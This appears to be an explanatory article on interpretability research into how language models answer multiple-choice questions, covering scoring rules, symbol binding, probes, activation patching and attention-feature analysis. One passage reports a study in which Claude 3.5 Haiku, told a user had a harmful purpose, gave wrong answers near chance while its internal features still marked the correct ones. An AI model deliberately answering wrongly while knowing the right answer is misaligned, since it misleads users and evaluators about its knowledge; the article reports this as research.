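# How language models answer multiple-choice questions: scoring the options directly or building the answer in stages

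## The task and two accounts of how a model does it

In multiple-choice question answering, a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, reads a question with a short list of possible answers and replies with the letter of one of them. This is one of the most common ways to test such models, mostly because a script can grade each reply by comparing one letter with an answer key. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, contains roughly 16,000 such questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting.

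The letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question depends on the order in which the options are listed, not on the subject matter. A model that knows the material therefore still has to work out which letter to give, and researchers have two main accounts of how it does this. In the first, the model scores each option for correctness and gets the letter of the best one along with its score. In the second, the model chooses an option and then finds its letter in a separate step.

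### What a correct reply takes

A typical prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which of these materials is a metal?
(A) glass
(B) copper
(C) rubber
(D) cotton
Answer: (
```

Each option consists of a label, such as B, and an option text, such as "copper". The prompt ends with an open bracket so that the model's prediction does not spread over several versions of the same letter. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they often have several tokens for one letter, for instance with and without a space in front. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ended their prompts with the bracket for this reason in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*.

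To answer this question correctly, the model has to judge the options and choose copper. It also has to connect copper with B, a link that exists only in this prompt and can't be learned from training on chemistry. Then, at the end of the prompt, it has to give the token B a higher probability than A, C or D. A wrong letter doesn't show which of these failed. To deal with this, Lieberum and colleagues set aside how a model finds the correct text and studied how, given that text, it finds the label. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that state the answer. One tells the model that corn is yellow and then asks for the colour of corn, so the model has little left to do except produce the letter next to "yellow".

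Symbol binding means linking an option's text to its label. The term comes from Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. People mostly give the same answer whatever order the options come in, and a model that binds symbols properly should too. In their example, GPT-3 gave A the highest probability both when A stood for pizza and when they reversed the list so that A stood for French beans. To measure consistency, they gave a model each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and recorded the share of orders in which it chose its most frequent answer text. A model that always replies A scores 25%, because each text stands next to A in a quarter of the orders. Scores vary widely between models. A low score can result from a failure to bind, a preference for the first position, or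 near-equal support for two texts.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in this research are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and updates it through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it, so whatever a layer adds at "copper" stays available there to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

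Two kinds of component do the writing. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the current position a head computes a query, at each position it can read it computes a key, and the match between query and key sets how much attention that position gets. What the head then copies is a separate matter, which a third quantity, the value, determines. One can therefore ask of any head where it looks and, independently, what it brings back. The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at a single position without reading any other. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is

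$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_{\ell,h} + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here the open bracket, into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of B is also a sum, apart from a common scaling factor, and each head and MLP contributes a term to it. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Lieberum and colleagues studied, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs can each directly raise or lower the logit of B.

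The vector at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the vector at the final position can draw on the whole prompt. The vector at "copper" can draw on the question, "glass" and the label B, but not on "rubber" or "cotton", so any judgment about copper stored there doesn't take those two options into account. The label B comes before the text of its own option, so its vector can record that it is the second label in a list but not that copper is right.

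### Scoring by an evaluator and scoring inside the model

An evaluator, meaning whoever grades the model, can turn output probabilities into an answer in two ways. Letter scoring shows the model all the options, as in the prompt above, and takes the label with the highest probability at the final position. With $x$ for the prompt and $p$ for the model's probability of a next token, the answer is

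$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(k \mid x).$$

The rule compares the four labels only with each other. A model might put most of its probability on some fifth token, perhaps the first word of a sentence, and letter scoring would still return a letter. Where a letter has several tokens, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, pool them. If $T(k)$ is the set of tokens for label $k$ and $g(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, the label's score is

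$$z_k = \log \sum_{v \in T(k)} e^{g(v)},$$

and the label with the highest $z_k$ wins.

Text scoring leaves the letters out and measures how probable each option text is as a continuation. A text $a_i$ may run over several tokens, so the evaluator adds up their log-probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$s_i = \sum_j \log p(a_i^{\,j} \mid x, a_i^{<j}).$$

In the usual version, which many papers call cloze scoring, $x$ contains the question but no options. The evaluator runs the model on each option text separately, so the model never sees two options together. In the metal example, the words "which of these" would then refer to nothing. The raw sum of log-probabilities favours short texts, since every further token lowers the total. A two-token text with a probability of 0.5 for each token comes to 0.25, and a four-token text with 0.6 for each comes to about 0.13, so the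 shorter text scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. Evaluators often divide the sum by the text's length in tokens or characters, or subtract the log-probability that the text has without the question, which corrects for phrases that are common anyway. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without labels and the evaluator scores the texts. The model can then compare the options without having to match each one to a label.

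Robinson and colleagues wanted evaluators to move from cloze scoring to letter scoring. They argued that cloze scoring confuses the probability of a sentence with the probability that it is the right answer. For example, when a model is asked which of several lines comes from *Macbeth*, the genuine line may score lower because its English is unusual. Letter scoring avoids this, lets the model compare the options, and takes one run instead of several. However, a model gains little from seeing the letters unless it can match each one to its option, an ability called symbol binding. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found large differences in accuracy between the two methods on the same tasks.

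Neither scoring rule describes what happens inside the model. Text scoring gives each option a number because the evaluator set up the runs to produce one. Letter scoring also gives four numbers, one for each letter token, but any mechanism would produce them, including one that had selected copper much earlier and was only retrieving its letter. An internal score, by contrast, is a quantity in the residual stream, at or near an option's own tokens, that is higher when the option is right and that later parts of the model use. Output probabilities alone cannot establish that such a quantity exists.

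### Direct scoring and assembly

On the direct-scoring account, each option gets an internal score of this sort, and the label of the top option follows without a separate labelling step. The main candidate for the score is a correct-answer feature, a direction in the model's vectors that is active on the tokens of the option the model treats as right. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, reported features of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. On this account, the model handles the metal prompt roughly as follows. As it reads, heads copy information about the label B onto "copper", and the feature becomes active there because copper fits the question. At the final position, a head attends to whichever option has the active feature and copies back the information on that option's tokens, including the label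 B, so the model chooses the option and retrieves its label in the same step.

On the assembly account, the model first chooses an option, by its content or its place in the list, and then works out the label. According to Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, the model selects an option soon after reading the last one and binds it to a letter only near the point of output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of looking inside models, describes a similar process as a small algorithm that computes a position from 1 to 4 and then looks up the label at that position. In the metal prompt, the model would first compute "second", and a later head would use that position to retrieve the label B. This is consistent with the rule about later tokens, because the model can represent B as the second label at that token even though it cannot yet represent it as the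 correct one.

Both accounts include symbol binding, but they disagree about whether the model ever selects copper, or the second option, before it represents that choice as B.

A model may well do some of both. Kamath and colleagues initially hypothesized such a mix, in which the final position uses the correct-answer feature to find the right option's text and picks up label information there, which then directs later heads to the label token. There is also reason to doubt that direct scoring can explain every case. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that some options are neither right nor wrong at the moment the model reads them. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the first hand can't be judged until the second appears. If the question comes after the options, the model cannot score any of them as it reads.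 The post allows that a model may still use such a feature where the prompt permits it, so it seems sensible to treat the direct-scoring account as a claim about ordinary prompts, where the question comes first.

### What each account predicts when labels or texts move

An experimenter can help distinguish the two accounts by shuffling the labels while leaving the texts in place, or by moving the texts while leaving the labels in their usual order. Both accounts predict that a model that answers correctly will change its letter in either case, so the useful predictions are about the model's internal state.

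| | Labels shuffled, texts in place | Texts moved, labels in place |
|---|---|---|
| The options | (D) glass, (C) copper, (A) rubber, (B) cotton | (A) cotton, (B) rubber, (C) glass, (D) copper |
| Correct letter | C instead of B | D instead of B |
| Direct scoring | The high score stays on the second option; C arrives together with the choice | The high score moves with copper to the fourth option; D arrives together with the choice |
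| Assembly, early | The chosen option is still "second", or still "copper" | "Second" becomes "fourth"; "copper" stays "copper" |
| Assembly, late | The letter changes from B to C | The letter changes from B to D |

Shuffling the labels is a sharper test of whether a separate labelling step exists. In ordinary prompts the second option is always labelled B, so a signal that appears to mean B may really mean "second". Giving the second option the label C makes it possible to distinguish the two. Assembly predicts that, after the options and before the output, the model's state first marks the second option exactly as it did before the shuffle, then marks C. Direct scoring predicts no such earlier stage outside the options themselves.

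Moving the texts can show whether an early choice is a text or a place in the list. It cannot separate the effect of position from that of letter, because both change together. It may also change the scores slightly, even in a pure direct-scoring model, because copper in fourth place comes after all three of its rivals, whereas in second place it came after only one.

*MIB* combines the two changes. Suppose one run uses the original metal prompt, where the answer is B, and another uses the labels Q, Z, R and X with copper in fourth place, where the answer is X. An experimenter copies part of the internal state at the final position from the second run into the first. If that part holds the letter, the first run will output X. If it holds the position, the model will look up the fourth label in its own prompt and output D, which is the right answer in neither run. Pure direct scoring would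 not produce D. Before information from the options reaches the final position, the state there amounts to "find the correct one" in both runs, so the output should stay B. Afterwards the state carries X, so the output should be X. An output of D would therefore be strong evidence for a position index. It would not show how the model arrived at "fourth", which the *MIB* algorithm does not specify, and the index could still depend on scores for the individual options.

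## Methods for looking inside the model

The copying in the *MIB* experiment is an example of activation patching. Most findings on multiple-choice answering come from this method and four others: the logit lens, logit attribution, linear probes, and splitting attention scores into features. In their basic form, these four read a model's state without changing it, so they are quick to apply across many layers and positions. But they can't show on their own that the model uses the information they find.

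### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, converts a model's vector into token scores before the last layer. A researcher takes the vector $x_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, applies the normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$ that the model itself uses at the end, and gets a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(x_\ell).$$

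Doing this at every layer gives a curve for each of A, B, C and D. Wiegreffe and colleagues plot these curves next to the highest score of any other token to show where the labels overtake the rest of the vocabulary. They use both logits and probabilities because each can miss information that the other shows. If a layer adds the same amount to every token's logit, the logits rise but the probabilities don't change. When a layer pushes C's logit far below average, the probability of C barely changes because it was already close to zero.

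The lens assumes that a vector halfway through the model has the same format as one at the end. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), this often holds for the residual stream but less reliably for the outputs of single components. A variant called the tuned lens applies a small trained correction for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used this variant and found that early layers mostly favour very common tokens. An early lead for A might therefore mainly reflect how often A occurs in ordinary text.

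Even with the right format, the lens doesn't show what later layers do with a vector. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. This matters for the assembly account because, if the final position holds "the second option" for several layers before it holds B, the curve for B could stay flat during that time even though the model has already chosen.

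### Logit attribution

Since a label's logit is a sum of contributions from heads and MLPs, a researcher can calculate each contribution separately. For a component with output $f$, the direct contribution is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\,W_U f,$$

where RMS, the root mean square of the entries of the final vector, is the scaling factor that the model applies before output. Lieberum and colleagues keep only the four entries for A to D and subtract their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 3 to the logit of B and 1 to each of the others. The average is 1.5, so the head's net contribution to B is 1.5. An MLP that adds 5 to all four labels gets a net contribution of 0.

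Subtracting the average score of the four labels works for studying how the model picks one letter over another. It also removes the effect of any component that makes the model answer with a letter at all, since such a component raises all four scores together. Lieberum and colleagues knew this when they chose the method. The alternative is to subtract the average over the whole vocabulary.

Attribution measures only direct contributions. A head that influences where a later head attends may be essential even if it adds almost nothing to the logits itself. Lieberum and colleagues compared direct effects with total effects, which include everything a component does through later parts of the model, and found that the two agreed only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect because it supplies information to later heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had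 much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but later layers might reduce logits that are too large. The attribution calculation also treats the RMS as fixed, although changing a component changes it too. The resulting error is usually small, but it can matter in the last few layers, which contribute most of the final vector's size.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. The training data are vectors $r$ from one layer and one kind of position, across many prompts, each with a known answer to some question, such as whether the option at that position is correct. Training produces a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$, and the probe's prediction is

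$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top r + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the predictions hold up on new questions, the information is present in the vectors in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Training separate probes for each layer and position shows where it first becomes readable.

Accuracy can be a misleading score for a probe. With four options, a probe that labels every option incorrect is right 75% of the time. Wong and colleagues instead measured how reliably a probe ranks correct options above incorrect ones, and how often the correct option gets the highest score of the four. They also kept all four options of each question together in either the training data or the test data.

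A probe can still do well by memorising which words tend to go with which answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, which assign answers to words at random. If a probe learns the random assignments just as well, its score comes from memorisation. In multiple-choice prompts, a probe may also confuse a label with its usual position. Wong and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling the labels and retesting the same probes without retraining them, which let them work out when the model chooses an option and when it chooses the option's letter.

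Information can also be readable inside a model without affecting its behaviour. To test whether it has an effect, a researcher has to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study broke the probe's direction into smaller learned components and removed them in groups of equal size. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe's direction can thus consist largely of components the model hardly uses.

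### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a piece of internal state affects the answer. It needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. Take the question about which material is a metal, and move copper from A to B:

```
Corrupted prompt      Clean prompt
(A) copper            (A) glass
(B) glass             (B) copper
(C) rubber            (C) rubber
(D) cotton            (D) cotton
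```

Researchers usually call the contrasting prompt "corrupted", but there is nothing wrong with it, and the model should answer it correctly with A.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, where the answer is B, and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the logit of B.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the final position after layer 20, replace the vector with the saved one. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
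4. Note the new logit of B, and repeat for other layers, positions or components.

A common way to express the result is a fraction called faithfulness. With $\ell$ now standing for the logit of the clean answer, here B,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In a made-up example, suppose the logit of B is 12 in the clean run, 8 in the corrupted run and 11 in the patched run. The faithfulness is then (11 − 8) / (12 − 8) = 0.75, so the patch recovered three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a negative value means that it lowered the logit of B below its level in the corrupted run. Values above 1 occur when the patched run gives B a higher logit than the clean run did.

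The logit of B alone can mislead, since a patch might raise every label at once. Here are two possible outcomes, again with invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of A | Logit of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Patched, first outcome | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Patched, second outcome | 15 | 11 | −4 |

Both patches score 0.75 when measured by the logit of B. When measured by the difference between the logits of B and A, the first still scores 0.75 but the second scores 0, which is right because it leaves A exactly as far ahead as before. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that simply damages the model tends to lower whichever answer was ahead,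 which also improves the difference, so the separate logits are worth checking too. They are more critical of probabilities, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

*MIB* uses a fraction of the same form to measure how much of the model's normal logit difference remains when only a selected set of components, called a circuit, keeps its normal values. A faithfulness of 0.75 therefore means something different for a circuit than for a single patch.

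The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a piece of state from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer B, while copying from corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each fetch the letter alone, restoring either one in the corrupted run brings B back. Corrupting one of them in the clean run changes little, because the other still fetches the letter, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one disrupts the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring B back. Real models do have redundant heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the effect of a missing one.

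Patches late in the model succeed almost automatically. Replacing the whole vector at the final position after the last layer always gives a faithfulness of 1, since the output depends on nothing else. The informative result is how early a patch starts to work. A researcher can also narrow the patch down. Wong and colleagues changed only the part of a vector that lies along a probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1:

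$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupted}} + (w^\top r_{\text{clean}} - w^\top r_{\text{corrupted}})\,w.$$

Patching only along the probe's direction tests the specific signal that the probe reads and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may spread the same information over several directions, and a change along one of them may be too small to matter.

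### How the contrasting prompt defines the question

Patching can only find parts of a model whose state differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds where the model handles the person. It won't find whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that is the same in both. In multiple-choice experiments, the choice of prompts therefore determines which steps patching can find.

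Moving copper from A to B, as above, changes both its position and its label. Changing only the labels isolates the last step. For example, one prompt can use A, B, C and D and the other Q, Z, R and X, with the option texts in the same order. Copper is second in both, so copying a vector that holds only "second" from the second prompt into the first doesn't change the output. If the output changes from B to Z, the vector held the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried both changes on Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The decisive layer was 24 when they moved the text and 29 when they replaced the letters with numbers. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 the label at that position.

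Changing only the question helps researchers study how the model judges the options. If the new question asks which material is transparent, the answer becomes glass, but the options and labels keep the same tokens. Any difference in the vectors at "copper" must then come from the question. Patching those vectors tests whether they represent the model's judgment of that option, though they may also carry other information about the question, such as its topic. This contrast is less useful at the final position, because the chosen option's text, position and label all change at once.

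### The colour-copying task

In the colour-copying task of Wiegreffe and colleagues, which includes the question about yellow corn, the prompt states the answer, so missing knowledge can't be the cause of wrong letters. The three wrong options are other colours, drawn at random from the ten in the dataset. Each of the 105 test questions has 12 versions, with the right colour in each of the four positions under each of three sets of labels (A to D, Q/Z/R/X and 1 to 4).

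The researchers first asked the models to name the colour without giving them any options, and every model scored 100%. If a model then fails with lettered options, the cause can't be a lack of knowledge or an inability to copy a word from the prompt. Many of the models scored at or near 100% on the colour questions with lettered options but far lower on MMLU, so their errors on MMLU must come mainly from the difficulty of the questions. *MIB* has an expanded version of the colour task with 260 questions. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 100% on it and 58% on a set of harder school science questions. GPT-2 Small, a much older model, scored 6% on the colour task, below the 25% expected from guessing among the labels, presumably because it could output any token and often didn't output a label.

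The colour task has weaknesses as a test of how models normally answer questions. A model could answer from memory that corn is yellow, without using the prompt, so Wong and colleagues wrote "this object" in place of the object's name. A more serious weakness is that only the right option's word has already appeared, so an internal signal on "yellow" might mark either the correct answer or a repeated word. For this reason they trained their probes on ARC-Easy, a set of elementary and middle-school science questions, and used the colours as a further test. The colour task gives good evidence about how a model gets from a known answer text to its label, but weak evidence about how it decides which text is right.

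### Splitting attention scores into features

Patching can show that a head matters for the answer, but not why the head attends to copper rather than glass. Kamath and colleagues developed a method for explaining this that relies on sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is how much of it the vector contains. People name a feature after the texts on which it is active.

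A head's attention score between two positions comes from multiplying a query at one by a key at the other. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias terms}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $z'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $s_{ij}$ is a fixed number computed from the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues add an error term for what the autoencoder misses, and sort the pairs by the size of their contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "a multiple-choice answer is due" has activation 2 at the open bracket, a correct-answer feature has activation 3 at "copper", and $s_{ij}$ for this pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to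 the head's score for copper. A second calculation estimates how much of one feature's effect on another passes through each head, so researchers know which heads to examine.

A position's share of the attention depends on its own score and the scores of the other positions. If copper scores 3 and three other positions score 0, copper gets 87% of the attention. If glass also scores 3, copper gets only 48%, although its own score and the pairs that produce it haven't changed. Explaining why a head attends to one position therefore requires explaining why it doesn't attend to others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to search for such inhibitory effects by hand. Because error terms also hide parts of the computation, the researchers could not fully trace how the correct-answer feature arises from the question in their multiple-choice example.

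Researchers disagree about whether such features are the right units. *MIB* used publicly available autoencoders to compare them with the ordinary entries of a model's vectors. On ARC-Easy questions with Gemma-2 2B, swapping selected features produced the predicted answer letter 70% of the time on average across layers, compared with 82% for swapping selected ordinary entries. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) shows how to split attention scores without sparse autoencoders, and recounts an older dispute over whether attention explains a model's output at all. A list of feature pairs is best treated as a hypothesis about what an attention head does. Kamath and colleagues tested theirs by strengthening and weakening correct-answer features and checking whether the model's answer changed.

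### A stress test for claims about attention heads

Researchers often combine several of these methods to assign a head a role, such as "carries the chosen option". In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined how far such a combination can be trusted. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It did not include multiple-choice labelling.

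Quirke tested whether removing an attention head harms performance on the task, whether a probe can read the task from the head's output, and whether restoring the removed head's original output in the same prompt recovers performance. The fourth and strictest test was whether moving that output into a different prompt moves the computation with it. A claim about a head's role implies that the head would pass that test.

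On clock-time tasks, removing Qwen's five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head had therefore carried over general context from the first prompt and nothing specific to addition.

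Quirke's main table lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, with at least 70% of the damage repaired from the prompt side. None passed the fourth. In several cases the transfer had almost no effect. For example, it changed the log-probability by 0.001 for a Llama head that had repaired 100% of the damage.

These failures don't prove that the models lack a portable state. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The test covered only attention heads, so the state could be in MLPs or spread over the residual stream. The method detected a known task vector in Qwen when the receiving prompt didn't specify a task, and transferring the vector raised success from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the receiving prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. All the failed transfers had to override an explicit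 request, and Quirke had no successful test case for that situation in a full-sized model.

For multiple choice, the *MIB* swap is already a transfer test. It is also fairly well protected against the problem in the clock example, because general context carried over from the other prompt is unlikely to produce a letter that is correct in neither prompt.

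## Signals of correctness on the options

If a model scores its options directly, each option's tokens should carry a signal of whether that option is correct, and changing that signal should change the letter the model chooses. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers found correct-answer features on the right option and altered them to test the effect on the answer.

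### The World War II question

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B.

Anthropic had already analysed this prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others on the way to the output. In that graph, features for the letter B at the label "B" led directly to the output B. The graph showed where the letter came from, but not why the model took it from option B instead of A or C. The method treated each head's attention as fixed, so the graph left out the step that picks an option.

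Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by splitting the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They found that a fairly small group of heads carried the information about B to the final position. These heads attended to option B because correct-answer features on its tokens interacted with two parts of the query at the final position. One part is a feature that is active when the model is about to give a multiple-choice answer. The other is a bias term, which is the same in every prompt. The heads therefore always attend more to correct answers, and this preference is stronger when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Their diagram of the mechanism also includes incorrect-answer features, so the model may mark wrong options too.

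Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by steering the model, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in its internal vectors. In one experiment, they lowered the correct-answer features on option B. In two others, they also raised those features on A or on C. If the heads attend to whichever option has the strongest signal, the first change should weaken B, and the other two should move the answer to A or C. The model's answer changed with the steering, and the researchers regard the mechanism as validated.

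Some invented numbers show why raising another option matters. Suppose a head gives the three options these attention scores, and ignore the rest of the prompt:

| | Scores of A, B, C | Attention to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1, 4, 1 | 4.5%, 91%, 4.5% |
| Lower B by 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Lower B by 3 and raise A by 3 | 4, 1, 1 | 91%, 4.5%, 4.5% |

Lowering B alone leaves this head favoring no option, so the answer would depend on other parts of the model. Raising A as well makes the head clearly favor A.

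The steering changed only the keys, so the values that the heads copy still linked 1945 to B. The answer changed because the heads attended to a different option. This is good evidence that the model uses the signal to choose between options.

The steering result is weaker evidence about how the model then produces the letter, because it doesn't distinguish a letter from a position. The labels were in their usual order, so B was also the second option, and a head that copied "second" for later layers to convert into B would have responded to the steering in the same way. Kamath and colleagues interpret the copied information as the letter because of the features they found.

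The experiment also doesn't show which token carries the signal. The steered tokens ran from the start of one option's text to the start of the next. For option B, that includes the year 1945, the line break after it and the label "(C)". Including the line break and label makes sense because the tokens just after an option are the first ones that can draw on the whole of it.

A steering direction that moves the answer as expected at one strength may not mean what its name suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Adding together two vectors that each work for one task can also steer the model towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt trained these vectors on the steering tasks themselves, whereas Kamath and colleagues used features they had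 found by other means, so the risk is probably smaller in their case. Still, they steered on one question, and a broader test would have to check the same feature, unaltered, on many questions.

### How the features arise

Whether 1945 is correct depends on the question, so correct-answer features can't come from the option alone. Kamath and colleagues traced them to features at the token 1945 that represent that year as the end of World War II, and to features in the question that represent the end of World War II. The signal therefore seems to come from a match between the model's information about the option and what the question asks for. Because of the error terms, it is unclear how the two groups of features combine.

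Another case study in the same paper suggests how a match like this could work. The researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It said yes, and it said no when they replaced yellow with red. They traced the "yes" to correct-answer features and the "no" to features for false statements about equalities.

Kamath and colleagues found that two sets of attention heads compared the colour in the prompt directly with the banana. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour. One set, the concordance heads, attends from the colour back to "banana" when the two fit together. The other set, the discordance heads, does so when they don't. The concordance heads produce a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to the correct-answer features. The discordance heads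 produce a feature for discordant statements, which leads to the features for false statements.

In the prompt about yellow, the researchers weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing no to yes through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing yes to no through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an answer may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it, much as people can reject a wildly wrong answer to a multiplication problem from its size alone.

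The same concordance heads responded similarly when the model had to say whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum and then compared it with the stated answer. A feature for numbers five apart matched the 5 in the sum, and the heads attended to it.

If the options in a multiple-choice prompt get their signals this way, the model can judge each option as it reads it, without first producing its own answer. But the researchers didn't trace these heads in the World War II question, and a yes-or-no question contains only one statement to check. The banana case shows that Haiku has a mechanism that could produce correct-answer features, but not that this mechanism produced the features on 1945.

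### Correct-answer features when the model gives the wrong letter

When a model answers a question correctly, a feature on the correct option could represent either that the option is correct or that it is the model's choice. To distinguish the two, researchers need questions where the model can identify the right answer but gives a different one.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied such a case with 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly when they appeared alone. When the researchers added a statement that the user had a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129). This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a reader who saw only the letters might conclude that the model didn't know the answers.

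Goel and colleagues summed the correct-answer feature's activation over each option's tokens and compared the totals. The feature was weaker on the correct options than it had been without the harmful purpose, but the correct option still had the higher total in about 93% of cases. If the letter had depended only on which option had the higher total, accuracy would have stayed at about 93%. The feature therefore follows the right answer more closely than it follows the letter the model is about to give.

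This result supports the direct-scoring account's claim that the options carry a correctness signal, and it does so across many questions without relying on steering. It also limits the account, because a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will output that option's label. In these prompts, the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option, so other information had affected the choice before the model produced a letter.

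Anthropic calls the work preliminary and asks readers to treat it like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The study covers one model and a small set of questions. Goel and colleagues left the other 7% of cases for later.

### Attention scores in open models

Other researchers have found scores for individual options in many open models, using a simpler method. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, ignored the letter the model gives and read an answer from a single attention head in the middle of the model. For option $i$, their score is

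$$S_i = q_N^\top k_{t_i},$$

where $q_N$ is the head's query at the final position and $k_{t_i}$ is its key at the line break after the option. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. Models normally adjust queries and keys for their positions before multiplying them. Tulchinskii and colleagues left this step out so that an option's distance from the end of the prompt wouldn't affect its score.

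They used 5% of the questions in each dataset to find the best head, then tested it on the rest. The table compares the head's accuracy with that of the answer letters the model itself gives. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text, and CosmosQA tests understanding of a passage. The models are base versions, not trained to follow instructions.

| Model and dataset | Model's letter | Best single head |
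|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CosmosQA | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, HellaSwag | 82.5% | 82.1% |

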